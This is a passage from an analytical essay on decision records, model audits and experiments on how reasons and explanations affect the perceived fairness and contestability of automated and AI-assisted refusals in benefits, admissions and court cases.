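| What material did the decision rest on? | The hearing recording, timesheets, the warning letter and the model's draft |
| Who or what decided? | The named referee, who adopted the draft with two changes |
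| Which rule applied, and how? | The misconduct provision, and why these late arrivals met it |
| What was the result, and how far does it extend? | Refusal of benefits for this job loss, from a stated date |
| What does the result not establish? | That the employer was entitled to dismiss her |
| What must stay true for it to hold? | She has not since qualified again through new work |
| Can someone repeat the decision? | The model's draft perhaps, but not the referee's view of the witnesses |
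| Where and on what grounds can she challenge it? | The next appeal body, its deadline and the grounds it accepts |

The model's draft belongs in the row for material. *Record Sufficiency* treats a model's output as part of the evidence and requires a separate statement of who adopted it and under which rule. If the file contains only the signed ruling, a reader can't tell the draft from the referee's reasons. The agency would need to keep the original draft, the version of the model that wrote it and the referee's changes. Since a language model can give different answers to the same input, the record should also state whether a rerun would reproduce the draft.

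*Record Sufficiency* separates four properties of a decision record: whether it has the required form (conformance), whether its answers are specific enough to use (adequacy), whether they are true (fidelity), and whether the decision was right (merits). Software can check only conformance. The paper's basic format check accepted a record in which all 19 answer fields were empty. Stricter checks rejected it but would still accept a stock phrase. One real statement in the platform database had the word "VIDE", French for "empty", in a required field.

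Fidelity is the hardest to establish. In one test, an accurate record of a disputed decision was altered to show the dissenting vote as agreement. The false record passed every check because the checks used only the record itself. Only a comparison with a log that the decision-maker did not write would reveal the change. In Nevada, such a log could show when the referee opened the transcript, how long the draft was on her screen and what she changed. It would not show what she thought, but a ruling signed forty seconds after the draft appeared would be strong evidence against a statement that she had weighed the testimony.

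An accurate record is useful even when the decision is wrong. In an example from the same paper, software applied a rule about clinical trials to a change made before the study started, though the rule covered only later changes. The record listed both dates and the rule, so a reader could find the mistake by applying the rule again.

### Records about the model

A claimant's record shows how the agency handled her case, but not whether the model recommends refusal more often for people with her accent or occupation. Caputo proposes a separate record of such patterns, a "Model and System Dossier", which would accompany any system an agency relies on to make rules or decide cases. US federal agencies reported more than 3,600 uses of AI in their 2025 inventory, 445 of them "high-impact".

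The Dossier would describe what the system does and how much discretion its human reviewers have, including whether they use it in practice. It would cover the training data, error rates for different groups of people, tests designed to make the system fail, and a plan for monitoring. It would also list the officials responsible, the vendor's limits on disclosure, and every change to the system. It would include any reasons the system writes, along with their known limitations, because Caputo accepts that the reasons may not reflect what drove the output. He recommends testing the reasons against the system's behaviour in similar cases, much as the agency could by deleting the late arrivals from the file.

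His proposal also covers model updates. An agency that wants to change a rule must normally follow a public procedure, but it could change results just as much by replacing one model with another. Suppose Nevada's model recommends approval in 55% of a set of test appeals and, after an update, in 45% of the same appeals. No statute has changed, yet at least one claimant in ten would get a different recommendation. Caputo would require the agency to give notice and explain the expected effect whenever an update materially changes outcomes, the factors behind them or the groups affected. If the update in effect changed the rule, the agency would have to follow the procedure for amending it.

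Under Caputo's standard of "deference to audit", courts would presume that the technical side of a decision was reasonable if the agency had kept the Dossier, tested the system and obtained independent verification. Claimants could still win by pointing to a specific flaw, such as a bias the tests had missed. Caputo prefers this to asking agencies to explain each AI-assisted decision in the traditional way, which he thinks rewards agencies that can tell a good story about the output.

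Courts are better at checking whether an agency ran its tests than at evaluating a model, so the standard suits them. It is less useful to the individual claimant. A system could be right in 96% of an audit's test cases and still decide her case wrongly. She would need the record of her appeal to find the error, and probably a lawyer to find a flaw in the Dossier. Caputo also wants agencies to give claimants individual explanations and help with appeals, which would meet part of this need. But a presumption in the agency's favour should cover only the system, not the findings about her.

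The two kinds of record are most useful together. Suppose auditors discover that one version of the model ignored photographic evidence. If each decision record names the version that wrote the draft and lists the material in the file, the department can find and reopen the appeals of every claimant who sent a photograph while that version was in use.

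## Experiments on how people respond to reasons

Most corrections begin when someone reads a decision, doubts it and objects, although an auditor who finds a fault in a model can also reopen old appeals. Whether people object depends partly on the reasons they receive. Researchers have mostly studied this by asking people to imagine an unfavourable decision and rate it. These ratings are good evidence of what makes a decision feel fair, but much weaker evidence of whether reasons help people notice a wrong decision.

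### Letters to a refugee, a mother and a student

In *Bridging the Human-Automation Fairness Gap*, Henning and Langenbach (2024) of the Max Planck Institute for Research on Collective Goods in Bonn showed three short cases to 4,250 people chosen to match the German population in age, gender and education. An asylum seeker asked to move from a reception centre in Cologne to one in Hamburg, near his sister. A mother who worked from home wanted a bilingual daycare place within walking distance. A business psychology graduate applied for a master's degree in psychology. All three were refused.

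Half of the participants read letters signed by an official. The other half read unsigned letters, which stated that the decision was fully automated. Each letter gave one of five levels of reasons. The table shows these levels for the student's case, with the average rise in perceived fairness across all three cases.

| Condition | What the student's letter added to the refusal | Rise, human decision | Rise, automated decision |
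|---|---|---|---|
| No reasons | Nothing | – | – |
| Placebo | The decision follows the applicable regulations | 0.39 | 0.30 |
| Abstract rule | Admission requires a grade within the limit of 2.10 and a relevant degree | 0.34 | 0.48 |
| Counterfactual | The rule, and that 10 credits in biological psychology instead of 8 would have got her in | 0.74 | 1.10 |
| Causal | The rule, and that her 8 credits fell short of the requirement | 0.82 | 1.22 |

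Participants rated the fairness of the decision and the treatment of the applicant from 1 to 7, and the researchers averaged the two. Without reasons, signed refusals scored about 3.2 and automated ones about 2.7. Causal reasons about the individual case narrowed the gap to 0.17, and counterfactual ones narrowed it to 0.21. The gap was more than 0.47 in the other three conditions. An automated refusal with either kind of individual reason scored about 3.8, higher than a signed refusal without reasons.

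The gap almost vanished for the student, but in the daycare case it was still 0.26 for the causal letter and 0.36 for the counterfactual one. In the refugee case, differences of about 0.2 were not statistically significant, but this does not show that they were zero.

Even the best letters raised the average only to about 4, the middle of the scale. Every participant read a refusal, and people seem to care most about that. In an online experiment with 929 people, Pfeuffer, a psychologist at the Catholic University of Eichstätt-Ingolstadt, found that a favourable outcome predicted perceived fairness and trust better than any other factor. Esch, Fares and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in *AI-Based Decision Making*, a study with 329 people about the allocation of university course topics. Henning and Langenbach included no favourable decisions, so their results cannot show how much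 reasons matter compared with the outcome.

Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia, in *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, found that the gap also narrows when an AI judge holds a hearing or when its decisions are easier to interpret. Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap*, asked 7,651 people about sentencing, bail and arbitration, and report that the gap can disappear when a person reviews the algorithm's recommendation and makes the final decision. The AI arbitrator works in roughly this way. But participants in such a study have to assume that the review is genuine, and a company whose staff approve every recommendation might get the same ratings.

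### What the ratings reward

When an official had signed the letter, the placebo sentence had nearly half the effect of the full causal reason, although it gave the applicant no information. A lender in the United States could not lawfully use such a sentence to refuse credit. For automated decisions, the placebo sentence had only about a quarter of the effect, and participants rated it below the abstract rule. They may have been less willing to trust that a computer had complied with the regulations.

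The abstract rule did well where readers could apply it themselves. The refugee's letter said that only spouses and minor children count as family for a transfer, so anyone could see that a sister did not qualify. When the decision-maker was human, participants rated this letter about as fair as the one that spelled out the result.

In the student's case the same kind of letter did badly, and it scored below the placebo when an official had signed it. Henning and Langenbach suggest that the rule was too long. Another possible explanation is that readers who compared the rule with the facts had some reason to think the university had made a mistake. The student's final grade of 1.90 was within the only limit the letter mentioned, since lower grades are better in Germany, and her degree sounded relevant. Only the letters that mentioned her credits cleared this up. If that is what happened,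 the reason helped people to question a decision, but this is a guess, because the experiment was not designed to test it.

People can also rate a less useful reason as fairer. The mother's causal letter said the centres she had chosen were full, while the counterfactual letter said she could have had an offer if she had considered centres further away. She could act on the second letter, but participants rated the first as fairer, perhaps because the second seemed to blame her for wanting a place nearby.

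The letters were also simpler than most real explanations. The researchers wrote them by hand, using criteria that clearly decided each case, and they acknowledge that reasons may work differently when an official has discretion or a model relies on correlations.

### Fewer appeals, but which ones?

Researchers in Dublin measured something closer to what people would do. *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions*, a UCD Smurfit School press release about research with Trinity College Dublin, describes an experiment in which 859 UK adults imagined losing a court case that a judge or panel had decided with the help of AI. One group received no explanation, another was told how the AI worked (a process explanation), and a third was told how it had reached its recommendation (an outcome explanation).

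On a seven-point scale, cognitive trust (confidence that the process was reliable) rose from 2.82 without an explanation to 4.22 with one. Affective trust, the emotional side of that confidence, rose from 2.72 to 3.60. The intention to appeal fell from 5.26 to 4.46 with a process explanation and to 4.33 with an outcome explanation. The researchers attribute 61% to 72% of the effect of explanations on trust to respect.

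These differences are large for a short text, but the headline claim that people "trust" such rulings somewhat overstates the results. Cognitive trust ended just above the midpoint of the scale and affective trust below it, and participants still leaned towards appealing. The release does not report how much answers varied or describe a group whose case a judge decided without AI.

Appeals may have fallen because explanations helped people see that a ruling was sound, sparing them a hopeless appeal. Or explanations may have reassured people whether or not the ruling was right. The study cannot distinguish between these possibilities, because participants did not have to work out whether the court had made an error. The same is true of the Max Planck experiment.

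The difference matters a great deal to someone who should have won. Suppose a court issues 1,000 unfavourable rulings, 200 of them wrong. Suppose also that 60% of the losers appeal without reasons, and that giving reasons cuts the number of appeals by a fifth.

| | Wrong rulings appealed (of 200) | Sound rulings appealed (of 800) | All appeals |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reasons | 120 | 480 | 600 |
| Reasons help people tell wrong rulings from sound ones | 160 | 320 | 480 |
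| Reasons reassure everyone equally | 96 | 384 | 480 |

A court that counted only its appeals would see the same improvement in both cases, even though 40 more people get a wrong ruling corrected in one and 24 fewer do in the other.

The court could tell the two apart from its reversal rate, provided that the appeal judges decide correctly. They would reverse 20% of the appealed rulings when nobody received reasons, 33% if reasons helped people tell wrong rulings from correct ones, and still 20% if reasons only reassured them. The court cannot work out from a single reversal rate how many rulings were wrong, as the figures from online platforms showed. It learns more by comparing the rate before and after the letters change, as long as the rulings stay much the same.

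Researchers could test this directly with a small change to the Max Planck cases. Half of the participants would read that the asylum seeker's wife, not his sister, lived in Hamburg. For them, the refusal would be wrong under the rule, and a good letter would make them more likely to object and the other half less likely.

Nobody seems to have studied the question among people with a real case in a British court. The Nuffield Foundation's *AI and justice* (2026), a review of how researchers evaluate AI in the justice system, found no study of the effects on people whose own cases had gone through an AI-assisted process in the UK. The foundation's *AI and justice policy brief* (2026) reports limited UK evidence that even modest uses of AI to assist courts make the public see a process as less fair and transparent. Some evidence from other countries suggests the opposite among groups who already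 distrust the existing system. A person who has lost her home might read a letter giving reasons more suspiciously than a survey participant would, or might be too exhausted to read it at all.

### Whether explanations help people catch mistakes

Experiments that include wrong answers have mostly studied people who receive a computer's advice, so they bear more directly on the reviewer than on the person affected. In 2021 Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues at Microsoft Research published a study in which participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a model. Participants who could see how the model calculated its prices were better at predicting its estimates than those who could not. But when the model badly mispriced an unusual apartment, they were worse at noticing and correcting the error, apparently because they had too much information to attend to.

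Gagan Bansal and colleagues reported a similar problem the same year. Their participants judged whether reviews were positive or answered law-school admission questions, and an AI system about as accurate as they were gave them advice. Explanations made people more likely to accept the advice, whether it was right or wrong, and did not improve the combined accuracy of person and system.

A more encouraging 2023 study by Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues at Stanford had participants solve mazes with a simulated AI that sometimes gave the wrong exit. Explanations reduced people's reliance on wrong answers when the maze was hard and checking the answer with the explanation was much easier than solving the maze alone. On easier mazes, explanations made little difference. The researchers conclude that people weigh the effort of checking against the benefit, and that an explanation helps when it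 lowers that effort.

This fits the student's letter well. If the university had miscounted her credits, she could find the error by comparing the figure 8 with her transcript, but she would have nothing to compare with a statement that biological psychology contributed 30% to the result. It also suggests that a long draft ruling may not help a referee spot mistakes unless each finding links to the passage of testimony behind it.

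Recent studies have often measured outcomes other than the quality of decisions, such as trust. In a predictive-policing study, *Even explanations will not help in trusting [this] fundamentally biased system* (2025), participants' trust averaged 61 with a "hybrid" explanation and 41 with the other types. The title quotes one participant, and Gillis and Simons would probably agree with the remark. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026) reports an improvement in fairness in a study of parole decisions. Fairness is closer to decision quality than trust is, although a parole board could treat two groups more evenly and still make mistakes about individual prisoners.

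### Reasons a lawyer could not use

Some explanation methods are meant to be faithful, but a study of human-rights cases shows that a faithful explanation may offer a reader little. In *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques*, Namazov, Koref and Habernal (2026) trained a model to predict whether the European Court of Human Rights had found a violation, and it reached an F1 score of 0.77. They then used two programs to extract rationales, the fragments of the case text that mattered most to each prediction. MaRC hides as much of the text as it can while preserving the prediction. ISR tries several feature-attribution methods and keeps the fragments whose removal changes the prediction most.

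The researchers measured faithfulness in two ways. *Sufficiency* is how much of its confidence the model keeps when given only the fragments, and *comprehensiveness* is how much it loses when the fragments are removed. Both are measured relative to the model's confidence on a blank text. Suppose the model is 90% confident with the full case and 50% confident with a blank text. If it is 80% confident with the fragments alone, they recover three quarters of the difference, so sufficiency is 0.75. If it is 70% confident without the fragments, it has lost half of the difference, so comprehensiveness is 0.50.

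MaRC scored 0.61 for sufficiency and 0.78 for comprehensiveness, compared with 0.25 and 0.45 for fragments chosen at random. ISR scored 0.28 and 0.62.

For the human comparison, one legal expert marked the important passages in ten cases where the court had found a violation, five about fair trials and five about private and family life. A second expert saw only the extracted passages and judged whether they supported a finding of violation and whether they were enough to reach one. ISR's passages met neither criterion in nine of the ten cases, and MaRC's met neither in seven.

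The main reason was that the fragments made no sense. They included strings such as "stated that, based", parts of dates, and clauses that stopped before the important word. The first expert had chosen whole paragraphs or long continuous parts of them, which kept the order of events. These selections still totalled fewer tokens (words or parts of words) than MaRC's, 3,959 against 5,183.

Showing the whole sentence around each fragment would easily fix part of this problem, but it would not make the fragment relevant to whether a state had violated someone's rights. The lawyers in Górski's experiments had the same difficulty.

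The result needs some caution. The work cost thousands of euros, so only one expert took part, judging ten cases. The faithfulness scores are also weaker than the researchers suggest. ISR's sufficiency was barely better than chance, and when the model was given only MaRC's fragments, its F1 score fell from 0.77 to 0.58, compared with 0.51 for random fragments. A further test, which retrained the model without the highlighted words, produced yet another ranking of the methods. The expert may therefore have found some fragments inadequate because they did not capture the model's reasons well.

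The researchers also asked three open-weight language models to stand in for the second expert. The best agreement on sufficiency was 0.40, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The margin of error ran from 0.05 to 0.71, so the result is too uncertain to justify replacing a lawyer with a model.

All ten cases ended in a violation, so this study did not test whether rationales help people spot a wrong prediction. Broken fragments might have helped an expert do so, because a lawyer has good reason to distrust a prediction of a violation that is based on a date and a section number.

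### "The Case Against Explainability"

Perhaps institutions should stop offering such explanations to the public if a sentence that explains nothing makes a refusal seem fairer and a program's actual grounds mean nothing to a lawyer. *The Case Against Explainability* (Wasserman Rozen, Elkin-Koren and Gilad-Bachrach, 2023) comes close to this view. It identifies four purposes of giving reasons in law: improving the decision, allowing people to contest it, respecting people as autonomous agents, and strengthening the decision-maker's authority. It argues that machine explanations for the public serve only the last purpose.

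Wasserman Rozen and colleagues argue that having to write reasons improves an official's decisions because she thinks more slowly and worries about appeals and her colleagues' opinion. Explaining has no such effect on a model, they argue, as Peters also did. The experiments with letters cannot test this argument, since the outcome was fixed in advance. It seems right about a program running alone, but a duty to explain also affects the people who run the program. Wasserman Rozen and colleagues mention this influence and expect it to be small. It might have been considerable in Arkansas, where officials could hardly have explained each person's home-care hours without first finding somebody who understood the algorithm.

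On contesting decisions, Wasserman Rozen and colleagues think explanation methods produce clues for engineers, which a layperson cannot read and an institution can manipulate. They stress that the institution and the person contesting its decision have opposed interests, because a rejected borrower wants an explanation in order to change the result. The human-rights study supports them, since even a lawyer could not use the fragments. The student's letter is evidence against their view, because a university that applies written criteria can automatically tell her which one she failed, in a sentence she can check. Their objection is therefore strong against approximate explanations of complex models but weak against reasons taken directly from a rule-based program.

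These experiments leave open whether a machine can respect a person's autonomy. The UK participants evidently felt more respected when they received an explanation. One could argue that the court showed this respect by choosing to explain, whatever software it used. But feelings are poor evidence of respect, because in the Max Planck experiment the placebo sentence also raised participants' ratings of how appropriately the authority had treated the applicant.

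The data fit their claim about authority best. Explanations raised trust in an unfavourable ruling and reduced the wish to appeal, and the placebo worked even though it had no content. Wasserman Rozen and colleagues cite earlier research in which people complied more readily with a computer's request when it came with an empty justification. They also reproduce a 2017 survey showing that research on explanations that persuade users or raise their trust had grown sharply, while research on explaining how systems work had levelled off or declined. They think language models increase the danger.

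In the Max Planck experiment, however, the causal reason raised the perceived fairness of automated decisions four times as much as the placebo did. An institution that wants people to accept its decisions therefore has an incentive to give specific reasons. The ratings give it no incentive to give true ones, because participants could not have detected a false reason that matched the facts of the case, and a false figure of 8 credits would have reassured them just as well.

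The real student could have detected it, because she has her own transcript. Wasserman Rozen and colleagues admit that they offer no alternative to explanations. Without explanations, people would receive only a refusal, which participants rated lowest and which gives nobody anything to check. It would be better to judge an explanation by how many wrong decisions it helps people overturn, and to stop counting a fall in appeals as a success without checking which appeals disappeared.
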